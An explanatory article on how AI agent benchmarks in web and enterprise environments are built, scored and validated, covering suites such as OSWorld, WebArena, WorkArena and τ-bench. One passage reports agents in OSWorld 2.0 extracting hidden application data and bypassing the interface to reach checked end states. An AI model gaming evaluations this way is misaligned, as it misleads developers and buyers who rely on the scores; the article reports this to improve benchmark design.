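# Benchmarks of AI agents in simulated enterprise and web environments: building, validating and interpreting them

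## What these benchmarks are and how a score is produced

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for testing AI agents, which are programs that use a large language model to work through many steps on their own. Web and enterprise benchmarks put the agent in a browser, on a desktop computer or inside a company's business software, and give it an ordinary task, such as ordering a laptop from the IT catalogue or moving a customer to another flight. A program, a model or a person then judges whether the agent completed the task. The published score is usually the share of tasks judged successful.

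Earlier tests were narrower. MiniWoB consists of toy web pages where the agent performs tasks such as clicking a particular button or using a small text editor. Mind2Web, from 2023, compares an agent's actions with recordings of people using real websites, which penalises an agent that reaches the same result by another route. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) argued for checking functional correctness, meaning whether the execution achieves the goal. The later suites described below also check this, though their methods differ considerably.

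### One task from reset to verdict

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of desktop work, shows the configuration of a small bookkeeping task that has all the usual parts. The *instruction* is to update a spreadsheet of expenses with the recent transactions in a folder.

Before the agent starts, the benchmark's software resets a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one), downloads the spreadsheet and the receipt images to its desktop, and opens the spreadsheet. The result is the *starting state*. The *environment* is everything the agent can read or change, in this case the operating system, office programs and files. In a web benchmark, it is the websites and their databases.

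A language model acts through a *scaffold*, the software that feeds it observations and carries out its actions. In OSWorld, an observation is a screenshot, an accessibility tree (a text outline of the buttons, fields and labels on the screen) or both. The agent's *tools* are the mouse and keyboard; other benchmarks supply named functions, such as one that returns an item in a customer's order. In OSWorld, the exchange repeats until the agent outputs DONE, outputs FAIL because it judges the task impossible, or reaches the step limit, which was 15 in the original experiments. The *trajectory* is the ordered record of observations, actions and outputs.

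Then the *checker* (also called an evaluator, verifier, grader or oracle) runs. For the bookkeeping task, it brings the spreadsheet window to the front, copies the file out of the virtual machine, fetches a finished spreadsheet that the authors prepared as the *reference answer*, and compares a specified range of cells in the two files using a fuzzy-matching rule. The result is the *score* for this attempt.

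This checker does not examine how the agent did the task. An agent that types each amount by hand gets the same verdict as one that fills the cells with a script, provided the cells match. Some benchmarks also check the agent's actions. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) scores a similar office job with four criteria. Two check whether the agent took specific actions, namely viewing a project's chat history and typing the right name for a new file. The other two check the outcome, namely whether the file exists and whether it states that the client meeting has moved to next Thursday.

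A *task* is an instruction, a starting state and a rule for deciding success. In the code of BrowserGym, a framework that Drouin, Gasse and colleagues (2024) released with their benchmark *WorkArena*, each task is a set of functions: one prepares the starting state, one checks the result, one cleans up afterwards, and an optional fourth completes the task with a fixed script. Benchmark authors can use this last function, called a *reference solver*, to show that the task is possible.

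A benchmark always tests a model together with a scaffold. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports runs of one scaffold, Browser-Use, with 12 different models on the same 33 tasks, which helps isolate the model's contribution. Changing the scaffold while keeping the model also changes the score. When Zhou and colleagues deleted the advice to stop on impossible tasks from GPT-4's prompt, its success rate rose from 11.70% to 14.41%. Even a correct decision can fail in execution, for example when the software drops a modifier key or a click lands beside its target. *cua-speedrun* (2026) introduces a controlled desktop application that records the input it receives, to distinguish such faults from bad choices by the model.

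### The main suites

*WebArena*, by Zhou and colleagues, hosts its own working versions of a shop, a discussion forum, the code-sharing site GitLab, a store-management system and a map, filled with data sampled from real sites. It has 812 tasks. If a task asks a question, a checker compares the agent's reply with a reference answer by looking for an exact match, looking for required phrases, or asking a language model whether the two mean the same. If a task requires changing a site, a program inspects the page address, the page content or the database. *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) adds 910 tasks that need images, and its checkers can also ask a vision model about a picture or measure how similar two pictures are.

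Several benchmarks build on WebArena. WebArena-Verified has audited tasks and reference answers, and its checkers are deterministic. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses it in place of the original. WebArena-Pro, the newest, has 300 tasks across 20 self-hosted applications, and some of the tasks need audio or video.

**WorkArena** tests agents on ServiceNow, a cloud platform that companies use to run IT support, human resources and customer service. Drouin and colleagues wrote 33 kinds of task, such as filtering lists, filling in forms and ordering from catalogues, and run them on real ServiceNow instances, which the company offers free to developers. The checker typically queries the database for the record the agent should have created, but for some tasks it examines the displayed list, the page reached or the agent's reply. *WorkArena++* (2024) adds 682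 harder tasks that combine steps such as filtering lists and filling in forms.

**OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0.** OSWorld has 369 tasks on Ubuntu, scored like the bookkeeping example, with 134 different evaluation scripts. In 30 tasks, the request is impossible and the correct output is FAIL. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) replaced the short tasks with 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours and are spread over desktop programs and 31 self-hosted websites. A simulated user answers questions, new messages can arrive mid-task, and the checker tests the final state against about 27 checkpoints per task.

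**τ-bench.** The agent acts as a customer-service representative for a shop or an airline. It is given database functions and a written company policy, and it talks to a customer played by a second language model. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) counts a conversation as successful when the final database is identical to the one correct outcome and the agent's messages contain the required facts. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a telecom domain where the customer also has tools. In March 2026 Sierra, the company behind the series, released versions for voice calls and for large collections of company documents.

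*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a small software firm with GitLab, file storage, a project tracker, a chat server and coworkers played by a language model. Each of the 175 tasks has checkpoints worth points. Programs verify most checkpoints, and a language model verifies the rest.

*AssistantBench* (Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) and *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) both test agents on the live web. *AssistantBench* has 214 questions that take a person several minutes of browsing to answer. Its checker compares the agent's answer with a reference answer and gives partial credit. For a number, credit falls with the logarithm of the ratio between the two values and reaches zero at a factor of ten, so an answer twice the reference value scores about 0.7. *WebVoyager* has 643 tasks on 15 popular sites, and many have no single stable answer. People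 judged success from the full trajectory. The model GPT-4V also judged success, using screenshots and the final reply, and agreed with the people 85.3% of the time.

The scores in the original papers are now out of date. In 2023 the best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of WebArena's tasks, while computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample. The 2024 papers reported agent scores of 16.4% on VisualWebArena (people scored 88.7%), about 12% on OSWorld (people scored 72.4%), 42.7% on WorkArena and 59.1% on WebVoyager, and no system scored above 26 points on AssistantBench. By June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a later version of OSWorld.

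### Four stages between an agent and its score

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes such a percentage as the output of a four-stage pipeline: task construction, trajectory observation, scoring and reporting. Error can enter at each stage, so the percentage is not a direct measurement of ability. The bookkeeping task is simple enough to show how these errors arise.

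During task construction, the authors write the instruction, prepare the files and record the reference answer. If a receipt is too blurred to read, or the reference spreadsheet contains a mistyped amount, every agent will fail the task, however good it is, and careful work at later stages will not recover the lost information.

Trajectory observation means collecting evidence about the attempt. The checker may need only the final spreadsheet, but diagnosing a failure also requires the screenshots, actions, error messages and timestamps. If the log contains only the agent's text, a frozen spreadsheet program can look the same as a mistake by the agent.

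Scoring applies the rule to that evidence, so a flawed rule can produce a wrong score. For example, a rule that accepts an amount only as "12.50" fails a correct answer of "12.5", and a rule that checks too few cells can pass unfinished work.

Reporting turns many verdicts into one number, and the choice of number matters more than one might expect. *Binary completion* is the share of tasks in which the agent met every requirement. A *partial score* is the average share of checkpoints met, with weights where the benchmark sets them. Xu and colleagues use a stricter variant:

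partial score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the agent passed every checkpoint, otherwise 0)

An attempt that earns three points out of four scores 0.375 under partial credit and zero under binary completion. The best agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 39.3% under partial credit and 30.3% under binary completion.

A benchmark that runs each task several times can also measure how consistently an agent succeeds. Yao and colleagues proposed *pass^k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. If it succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks. With six successes in eight attempts, the ordinary success rate is 75%, but pass^2 is 15 ÷ 28, or about 54%. In their 2024 experiments,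 GPT-4o scored about 61% on the retail tasks for one attempt and about 25% for eight. Both scores come from the same verdicts on the same agent, but the second is lower because it measures how often a shop could rely on the agent to succeed in all eight attempts.

### Task validity and outcome validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for a trustworthy score. *Task validity* holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. *Outcome validity* holds when the checker reports success if and only if the agent did the task. If either condition fails, an agent may pass without the ability or fail despite having it.

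Outcome validity is easier to picture because an attempt has only four possible results. In the invented examples below, the agent must enter four receipts in the spreadsheet.

| | Checker reports success | Checker reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent did the task** | Correct verdict. The agent enters all four receipts, and the cells match the reference spreadsheet. | **False negative.** The agent enters all four receipts but writes a date as "3 May", and the checker accepts only "2026-05-03". |
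| **Agent did not do the task** | **False positive.** The agent types the right total and skips the individual receipts, and the checker reads only the total. | Correct verdict. The agent enters two receipts and stops, and the checker finds two empty rows. |

A success rate depends both on whether the agent completed each task and on whether the evaluator recognised that it did, as Gan, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, a study of 165 tasks selected from WebArena. The second factor matters: Dong and colleagues re-examined 150 recorded failures and judged 15.3% of them to be wrong because of faulty checkers or broken tasks.

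A correct verdict can still mislead about an agent's ability. If someone has left a finished copy of the spreadsheet in the folder by mistake, an agent can copy it over the old file. The books are then up to date and the checker correctly reports success, but the attempt gives no evidence that the agent can read a receipt. If a receipt is missing from the folder, the spreadsheet stays incomplete and the checker correctly reports failure, but this also gives no evidence about the agent. In both cases task validity fails while outcome validity holds. Zhu and colleagues also use "false positive" and "false negative" for the results of shortcuts and impossible tasks. The table uses the terms more narrowly, comparing the verdict only with the work actually done. This is more practical for repairs because it makes clear whether the checker or the task needs replacing.

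### Who relies on the scores

AI developers use these benchmarks most often, to decide whether a new model or scaffold is better than the last one and what to work on next. False negatives waste engineers' time on repairing behaviour that already works, and Dong and colleagues warn that failing to separate the sources of failure leads developers to work on the wrong component. Researchers who propose a new method depend on the same comparisons.

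A company that buys agents must decide whether to hand over a process such as refunds or IT requests, and to which product. Sierra lists enterprises among the users of τ-bench, along with researchers and model builders. For a buyer, a false positive is probably worse than a false negative, because it hides a mistake that will later reach a customer. Pass^k is also likely to be more informative for a buyer than a single-attempt average.

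Xu and colleagues built TheAgentCompany partly to inform economic policy on how AI may affect the labour market, and they drew on a US government database of occupations to choose its tasks. They caution against concluding from its results that any particular job faces full automation. The tasks cover only part of what people in those occupations do. With further analysis by labour specialists, the scores can help people judge which tasks within a job an agent might speed up or take over.

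## Choosing where the agent will work: live websites, hosted copies or simulators

Benchmark designers have to decide where the agent will work before they write any tasks. They can send it to live websites, host their own copies of websites, use a real business platform on a test account, give the agent functions that read and write a database, or have a language model simulate the environment. More realism usually means less control over the starting state, and each choice tends to bias scores in a particular direction.

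Many benchmarks combine more than one of these types of environment. TheAgentCompany uses hosted applications alongside simulated coworkers played by a language model. OSWorld resets its virtual machine before each task, but some of its original browser tasks used public websites, which kept changing after the benchmark was finished.

### Live websites

Live websites are the most realistic option, and they don't have to be built. The agent encounters the real layout, the current stock and any adverts that cover the page. But benchmark developers can't reset a live site between attempts or look in its database, so the checker has to work from the pages the agent saw or from its final answer. Many ordinary tasks are also off limits because they would have real effects, such as placing an order with a shop.

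Tasks on live sites also expire. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) drew 650 tasks at random from Mind2Web about two years after its release and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference trajectories. The share of impossible tasks is probably lower, because a task with an outdated trajectory may still be achievable by another route. They then built Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 surviving, rewritten and new tasks on 136 live sites. They left out sites with strong bot protection, such as CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to block programs). This was sensible, but it means that even a live benchmark covers only sites that agents can access.

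Some repairs are simple. *RMSWeb* (2026) moved expired flight and hotel dates into the future. It also ran all its models in the same period, because scores drift as sites change. Other repairs change how difficult the test is. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) reports that WebVoyager's creators have not actively maintained it, so each evaluator has patched it differently. Browser Use, an agent developer, dropped 55 tasks as impossible, although many were only difficult. Another developer, Skyvern, replaced a request for a five-star cookie recipe with one for a recipe rated at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find.

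Dropping tasks can change a score substantially. Suppose an agent completes 500 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks, or 78%. If the evaluator drops 55 of the tasks the agent failed, the score rises to 85%.

Authors can also write tasks that stay valid for longer. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) uses broad questions that an agent can answer from many different sites, and its checker judges only the final information. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) takes a similar approach, and its team has promised to check 23 web addresses and 20 tasks by hand at intervals and to archive every old version of the benchmark so that earlier scores remain interpretable. This approach works best for research questions. AssistantBench went further and kept only questions whose answers do not change. Xue and colleagues point out that this excludes anything time-sensitive and any task that requires the agent to act rather than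 answer a question.

Tasks on real sites can also demand little of an agent. Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that searched Google, opened a result and looked for the answer there, without using the site any further. It solved 51% of sampled WebVoyager tasks and 22% of sampled Online-Mind2Web tasks. *Back to Basics* (2026) labelled the interactions needed in 15,727 tasks from WebArena, WebVoyager, Mind2Web and the shopping benchmark WebShop. None of its labels covered uploading a file, drawing or editing a spreadsheet cell.

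### How OSWorld's Chrome tasks broke

The best-documented case of decay comes from OSWorld. In July 2025, Zhu and colleagues reported that 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section had broken because websites had changed their layout, addresses or functions. They found that the broken tasks lowered the measured success rate of UI-TARS, then the strongest open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points in that section.

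Many of the checkers identified page elements by HTML class or XPath. A class is a label that web designers attach to an element, mostly to control its appearance. An XPath is an element's address within the page, such as "the second list inside the third box".

Suppose an agent must filter a shop's listings to show only blue jackets. When the author writes the checker, the site gives every active filter the class "filter-active", so the checker finds the element with that class on the final page and tests whether it contains the word "Blue". Some months later, the shop's designers rename the class, a change shoppers wouldn't see. The agent still sets the filter correctly, but the checker can't find the old class and reports a failure.

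This is a false negative, and a changed web address has the same effect if the checker compares addresses. If the shop removes its colour filter, the task is broken and fixing the checker won't help. You can't tell from the score which of these happened, or whether the agent was just bad at using websites. Resetting the virtual machine made no difference because the part that had changed was outside it.

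It is safer to read 28 points as the most that the broken tasks could have lowered UI-TARS's score. They make up 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks, or 28%, so a loss that large would mean UI-TARS would have passed all 13 had they worked, which seems generous. Across all 369 OSWorld tasks, 13 broken ones can lower a score by at most 3.5 points, but anyone who used the Chrome section to judge browser skills would have been badly misled.

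Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing the whole environment when a benchmark is released, and advise against relying on external websites that keep changing. The OSWorld team later reissued its benchmark as OSWorld-Verified.

### Self-hosted copies

*OSWorld 2.0* uses custom-built websites for the services that matter to its tasks, including email, banking, team chat and visa applications. The paper says there are 31 of these sites, but its appendix names 48. Most have invented names, such as MailHub for Gmail, partly to keep an agent from going to the real service after it closes a tab.

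Each site stores its contents as JSON, a structured text format. Before an attempt, the setup software loads a prepared state, with the right emails, accounts and earlier messages, and starts the site. The agent then uses the site through a browser. When it stops, the checker compares the final state and any files the agent uploaded with the task's checkpoints. The blue-jacket problem mostly disappears, because this checker reads the stored data and does not depend on where anything appears on the page. A browser cookie keeps each agent's data separate, so many attempts can run at once.

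This control also lets authors schedule events that they could never arrange on a live site, such as the messages that arrive mid-task. The agent can still browse the open web, so the environment isn't completely frozen, but the authors control the sites that hold the task's own information.

A working copy is also much better than a set of saved pages. The original Mind2Web cached only parts of websites, so an agent that left the recorded path could not continue.

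But copies leave out a lot, most obviously the web's barriers against bots and its small nuisances. *WebForge* (2026), a benchmark of generated websites, calls environments such as WebArena "sterile" for this reason and adds pop-ups, cookie dialogs and network delays. Copies that run real software already include some of these obstacles. In TheAgentCompany, an agent that read pages as text got stuck because it could not close a welcome message in the file-storage program. WebArena's sites had rate limits that stopped agents from completing some tasks, which Zhu and colleagues count as a flaw in the benchmark.

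Changing content is harder to restore. *TimeWarp* (2026) partly solves this by hosting several versions of the same website, so researchers can test whether an agent copes with a redesign without waiting for one.

Scale may be the hardest thing to reproduce in a hosted copy. Xue and colleagues note that a full replica of a modern website is so difficult to build that hosted benchmarks cover only a few sites. Hosted copies also lack years of accumulated data. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) lists what distinguishes an operating company's data from demonstration data: duplicate customer records, large numbers of inactive prospects, and records that still belong to people who have left. In a copy without duplicates, an agent looking up a customer never has to decide which of two nearly identical records is the right one.

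*WebChoreArena* (2025) has one of the few direct comparisons that bear on how much these omissions matter, between its tasks on hosted sites and 70 tasks on real ones.

| Model | Hosted sites | Real sites | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 31.4% | −16.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8% | 24.3% | −12.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 5.7% | +2.3 |

The models rank in the same order, but the two stronger ones scored about a third lower on real sites. Some of that gap may come from harder tasks, since the tasks were different, and GPT-4o's 5.7% is only four successes. Still, the result supports using hosted copies to compare agents much more than quoting scores on those copies as success rates on the web.

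Copies can also raise scores because an agent may exploit a weakness in the benchmark's software that the real service does not have. *OSWorld 2.0* acknowledges this risk. Its review of 216 trajectories found that agents extracted hidden application data in about 14% of tasks and bypassed the visible interface in about a third. Some of these shortcuts would also work on real software, but a checker that reads only the final state cannot distinguish them from shortcuts that work only on the copy.

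### A real business platform on a test instance

WorkArena runs on ServiceNow itself, not a copy. The agent faces the same screens as an office worker, with difficulties that someone building a copy might not think to include. *WorkArena++* mentions very large page structures, non-standard HTML and complex interface elements. Benchmark designers have far more control than on a live site because checkers can query the database of the free test instance.

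Researchers who build a benchmark on a vendor's hosted platform don't own that platform. If the vendor changes the product, later agents take a slightly different test from earlier ones, and the researchers may be unable to restore the old version. Xu and colleagues wanted results on TheAgentCompany to stay comparable over time, so they chose open-source software that anyone can host. They contrast this with WorkArena, which depends on a platform hosted by another company.

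Test instances are also rather empty. Gruenbaum and colleagues, who work for the company Eon and are presenting an alternative, say that vendors' test environments contain little data and no history, and that WorkArena uses the product's demonstration data. Finding a support ticket is easier when there are few tickets, so scores may be too high on such tasks. The awkward interface can lower scores, because an agent that understands an office procedure can still fail on one product's unusual drop-down menu. Counting that failure is fair if the claim is about ServiceNow, but misleading if it is about office work in general.

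Where the licence allows it, benchmark builders can host the business platform themselves. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) does this with Odoo, an open-source program that companies use to manage stock, purchases, manufacturing and invoices. Every task in its benchmark, ERP-Bench, starts in its own container (an isolated package of software) with a fresh database. This keeps the real screens and business logic, and gives builders nearly as much control as a copy would. For enterprise tasks, it looks like the best compromise described here, though builders still have to obtain or create the data.

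### Databases behind functions

τ-bench has no screens at all, only functions that read or change a database. Authors can restore that database exactly between attempts, and a website redesign cannot affect the result.

The policy and the conversation are realistic, but Gruenbaum and colleagues observe that the databases are small and hand-written. Their benchmark extends the idea to simulators of 66 business products, all filled with records from one generated company. Agents can only read the data, so the benchmark cannot test whether they make changes correctly.

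A high score on tasks done by calling functions is no evidence that the agent can find the right button. This may not matter to a company that plans to connect its agent through functions. A different error comes from tasks where the agent should refuse a request, such as a refund that the policy forbids. The database should stay unchanged in these tasks, so an agent that does nothing can pass.

Whether agents work through a programming interface or through web pages is partly a separate choice from which environment they work in. Rana and Ivanov let agents attempt the same Odoo tasks either way and used the same checker for both. This lets benchmark authors measure how much of the difficulty comes from using the web pages.

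### A language model as the environment

A language model can simulate a single person, as in τ-bench and TheAgentCompany, or a whole website. To simulate a website, it takes the agent's action and describes the page that would follow. Adding a new site requires little more than a new prompt, which makes this approach attractive for training agents and trying out ideas.

Control is weak, however, because the state exists only in what the model has written unless developers store it separately, and the model can contradict itself. The model can also be too forgiving. A browser will reject a badly formed command, while a language model may infer the intended action and continue. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) took a useful precaution. After training agents in a simulated web, it also tested them on 150 tasks in a real Chromium browser, with no model playing the environment, and its software rejected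 and recorded invalid actions instead of silently repairing them.

Simulated people have similar problems. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes differences between language models and real users in how they communicate and judge the agent's work. Benchmark authors should at least use the same model to simulate people throughout. Xu and colleagues used one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the coworkers in all their experiments, so that no agent had more helpful coworkers than another.

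### What realism costs

TheAgentCompany shows how much work a realistic hosted environment can take. Its paper reports that 20 people spent more than two months and about 3,000 person-hours producing 175 tasks, or roughly 17 hours per task. The four main applications already existed as open-source software, but the team had to fill them with project data, prepare a starting state for each task, write the checkers and test everything. Xu and colleagues say that some of the more complex tasks took over 10 hours each, which suggests that a good part of the total went into work shared between tasks.

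For comparison, *AgentSynth* (2025) estimates about two hours of labour per task for τ-bench. This lower bound assumes three minutes per trial and excludes the time spent designing the database and its functions. The paper prices labour at $2 to $25 an hour, which gives $34 to $425 per task in TheAgentCompany. Those wages seem low for the software engineers and project managers who did the work.

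Generating many tasks from one pattern takes considerably less work. Experienced practitioners spent about 40 hours helping to define 29 workflow patterns for ERP-Bench, and software then turned these into 300 tasks. The 40 hours exclude engineering, so the figure is not directly comparable with 3,000, but the next hundred tasks would take very little extra work. Running agents is a separate expense. Rana and Ivanov found that agents working through the screens cost several times more than those using the programming interface on the same tasks.

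Benchmarks that run on live sites need maintenance after they are built. *WebCanvas* (2024) reports repairing 18 items in three months, with each repair taking about half as much human work as the original annotation. A hosted copy needs far less maintenance, so the effort of building one is easier to justify the longer people use the benchmark.

### Matching the environment to the claim

No single environment supports every claim about an agent, so the most useful question for a benchmark author is which claims they want to make.

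| Claim the author wants to make | Suitable environment | What the author still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can handle the web as it is now. | Live websites | Run all agents in the same period, date the score, and publish every dropped or altered task. |
| One agent is better than another, or agents have improved since last year. | Self-hosted copies, frozen at release | Avoid presenting the score as a success rate on real sites. |
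| The agent can cope when a website changes. | Several hosted versions of the same site | Keep the task the same across versions. |
| The agent can operate a particular business product. | The product itself, self-hosted if possible and otherwise on a vendor's test instance | Record the product version and add realistic amounts of data. |
| The agent follows company rules and changes the right records. | A database behind functions | Make no claim about using screens, and test an agent that does nothing. |
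| The agent asks people for missing information. | A hosted environment with people played by a language model | Fix the model version and compare a sample of conversations with real people. |
| A new training method looks promising. | A website played by a language model | Repeat the test in a real browser before reporting a result. |
| The agent is ready for use in a specific company. | A hosted test, followed by a supervised trial in the company's own systems | Treat the benchmark score as a reason to begin the trial. |

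## Writing tasks that test the intended ability

After choosing an environment, benchmark designers write tasks for the agent to attempt in it. For each task, they decide which ability to test, where the idea comes from, how much the instruction states, how long the work takes, which tools the agent may use, and whether the task is possible at all. A poor choice on any of these can produce a task that runs without errors but measures the wrong thing.

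### The ability to be tested

"Can edit a spreadsheet" could mean that an agent can use the program's menus and cells, or that it can get the file into the right state by any method. Authors should pick one meaning before writing the task.

In many OSWorld tasks, agents can do much of the work by typing commands instead of clicking. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed 361 of the tasks, in a version later than the July 2025 update. About 15% need only a terminal (a window for typed commands), such as a task to force a frozen word processor to close from the command line. In a further 30%, an agent can replace much of the intended clicking with terminal commands and Python scripts. For example, a short script can fill every blank cell in a block of a spreadsheet with the value above it. These percentages are estimates based mainly on reading the tasks. One reviewer classified every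 task, and the other gave a second opinion on a random sample.

Almost half of OSWorld's tasks therefore need little or no clicking. Epoch AI considers terminal tasks appropriate in a broad test of computer use, which seems right. But a model's score can rise because it got better at scripting, so a higher score doesn't necessarily show that it got better at using graphical interfaces.

Web benchmarks have a similar problem when a model can answer from memory. According to *Emergence WebVoyager*, about 15% of the original WebVoyager tasks have static, widely known answers, such as the release date of a Marvel film. A language model may have learned these answers in training. Benchmark developers can easily find most such tasks by asking a few models the questions without giving them a browser.

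### Where tasks come from

Companies rarely publish their real workflows, which involve private data and in-house tools. Public material is mostly introductory tutorials and complaints about single problems. *OSWorld 2.0* describes four ways to work around this lack of material, with very different yields.

A small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the final tasks. They learned each field by watching tutorials, reading documentation and trying the software. They then drafted tasks from Reddit discussions, online tutorials and their own work, and specified each task's instruction, input files and expected final state. A second annotator reviewed whether each draft was feasible, overlapped with other tasks or had ambiguous scoring. The person who proposed a task also prepared its files and wrote its checker.

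The other three sources each supplied only a small fraction:

- **Interviews** with practitioners gave high-quality ideas but cost too much to scale up.
- **Questionnaires** were quick to send out, but few answers became tasks. Respondents found it hard to judge the right level of complexity and rarely supplied missing details afterwards.
- **Proposals written by a language model** came quickly, but with unrealistic input files and unrelated operations strung together. They also left loopholes, because the designs did not anticipate other valid solutions. The team ended up using them only for ideas.

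The tasks are well controlled, but they probably reflect the people who made them. Research, education and creative production account for over 40% of the tasks, and the websites include a university reimbursement portal and a conference-review system. Someone who has learned payroll from videos may also miss what payroll clerks find difficult. The outside practitioners contributed only early ideas and did not check any finished tasks. Asking one practitioner per field to read the final versions would be an easy improvement.

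### How much the instruction should state

Epoch AI's best example of ambiguity is a slide-editing task from OSWorld. The agent must align the first text box to the right on slide 3, to the centre on slide 4 and to the left on slide 5.

"Align" could mean moving the box across the slide or aligning the text inside it. One reviewer found this ambiguous, while the other thought the word more naturally applied to the text. On two of the slides, several text boxes also form a single grouped object, so "the first textbox" could mean the top box in the group or all of its boxes, or the agent could move the whole group. One reviewer judged the task fatally ambiguous. The other correctly guessed that the agent should align the text in the top box of each group.

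An agent that moves the boxes neatly to the right, centre and left knows how to use the program but still fails. The reviewers noticed that people who were more familiar with the conventions for slides, images or code were less likely to find a task fatally ambiguous. Authors are usually very familiar with their own tasks, so they are poor judges of whether those tasks are ambiguous.

The effect of ambiguity on scores is hard to estimate. Epoch AI infers from people's 72% success rate on the original OSWorld that ambiguity affects at most 28% of tasks. That limit may be too low, because people can also guess correctly on an ambiguous task.

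Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, had a language model rewrite OSWorld's instructions to state the success criteria, using the checkers' code as a guide. People corrected a few of the rewritten instructions. Each agent then attempted each task three times. With the new instructions, GPT-5's success rate rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 70.2% to 73.1% and Kimi K2.5's from 50.8% to 55.5%. The share of tasks that GPT-5 completed on all three attempts rose from 45.4% to 57.6%.

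This gain is best read as the combined effect of clearer wording, changes to fit faulty checkers, and some extra help. One original instruction clearly called for the addresses of five self-service machines in Shenzhen, but the checker wrongly required exactly three. The rewritten instruction called for three, and the agent went from succeeding in none of its three attempts to succeeding in all of them. Another rewrite supplies the web address of a researcher's profile, so the agent no longer has to find it.

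The same experiment shows how a rewrite can damage a task. The name of a function in the checker misled the language model, which turned a request to brighten an image into a request to darken it. In a task to find the forum discussion with the most replies, the model gave away the discussion's name and address. People caught both mistakes. A model can draft clarifications, but someone has to compare each one with the task's original purpose.

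Ambiguity is also worth separating from plain error. "Make Times New Roman the default font" is ambiguous because it could apply to the open document or to all future ones. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also list a request to turn off "Dim screen when inactive" as ambiguous, but the fault there is in the checker. The agent turned off the dimming setting, while the checker examined a different setting that controls the inactivity timeout. A better instruction would not help much in that case.

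Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of OSWorld's tasks, which it considers a normal rate for AI benchmarks. Some tasks have wrong reference answers, or checkers that are too strict or too lax. Others have faulty instructions. One task refers to an "IMDB Top 30 list" that the reviewers could not identify. In another, a user asks what to do about an unwanted start page in Chrome. An agent that sensibly replies with advice fails, because the checker passes only agents that change the setting.

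### The WebVoyager audit

*Emergence WebVoyager* is the most systematic attempt to fix such problems in a web benchmark. Two annotators independently examined all 643 WebVoyager tasks, and the team compared how earlier studies had run them. The team found 11 shortcomings, five in how the tasks are framed and six in how evaluators run and report them.

| Shortcoming | Example or evidence | Proposed rule |
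|---|---|---|
| No required website | An agent that fails on a recipe site can search elsewhere. | Name the site, and count success elsewhere as failure. |
| Ambiguous wording | The instruction is to "book" a hotel, but the authors only meant "find". | Use the verb for the intended action. |
| Fixed dates | More than 75 tasks contain dates that expire. | Have a script insert dates a set number of days ahead. |
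| Dependence on the time of day | The agent must find locksmiths open "now". | State an hour, such as 10 a.m. |
| Easy tasks | About 15% have well-known answers. | Replace them with tasks that require browsing. |
| Different locations | ESPN's layout changes with the visitor's country. | Run agents from one country. |
| CAPTCHAs and outages | Some studies count them as failures, and others do not mention them. | Let a person solve a CAPTCHA on an essential site, and allow retries only for external faults. |
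| Different judging methods | One developer rechecked failures and unclear cases but not successes. | Use human judges until an automatic one is properly validated. |
| Subjective success | A judge may or may not accept a search for papers as finding one. | Write success criteria for each task, and have two researchers review it. |
| Inconsistent edits and exclusions | Developers removed different tasks for different reasons. | Remove dead tasks officially and recalculate old scores. |
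| Thin reporting | Most studies give only a success rate. | Report completion times and publish recordings. |

The revised benchmark has 535 tasks, and its annotators agreed on 95.9% of verdicts. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that controls a browser, completed 68.6% of the tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on WebVoyager. Operator's success rate ranged from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's site.

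The drop of 18.4 percentage points shows that the same agent can get very different scores on two evaluations called "WebVoyager". It doesn't show that OpenAI's figure was wrong, because the revised set contains harder tasks and forbids switching sites. OpenAI had also removed an unknown number of tasks and had not explained how it judged success. With so many differences, nobody can say how much of the drop came from any one rule.

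The rewriting also left some wording vague. The revised hotel task still requires a "highly-rated" hotel "near" the Louvre. Written criteria can help the judges agree on what those words mean, but the agent never sees the criteria.

### Guessing and asking

Epoch AI also argues for leaving some ambiguity in task instructions. People give human assistants vague instructions all the time, and a good assistant often makes a sensible guess. A benchmark with perfectly specified instructions wouldn't test this part of the job.

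This is a good defence when informed people would all make the same guess. It is much weaker when two careful reviewers disagree, as they did about the text boxes, because the agent then has to share the author's habits to guess correctly. A vague task tests guessing unless the agent can ask questions, as a human assistant can. It can then test whether the agent notices that something is missing and finds out what. Authors should decide which of these abilities they want to test and report the results separately.

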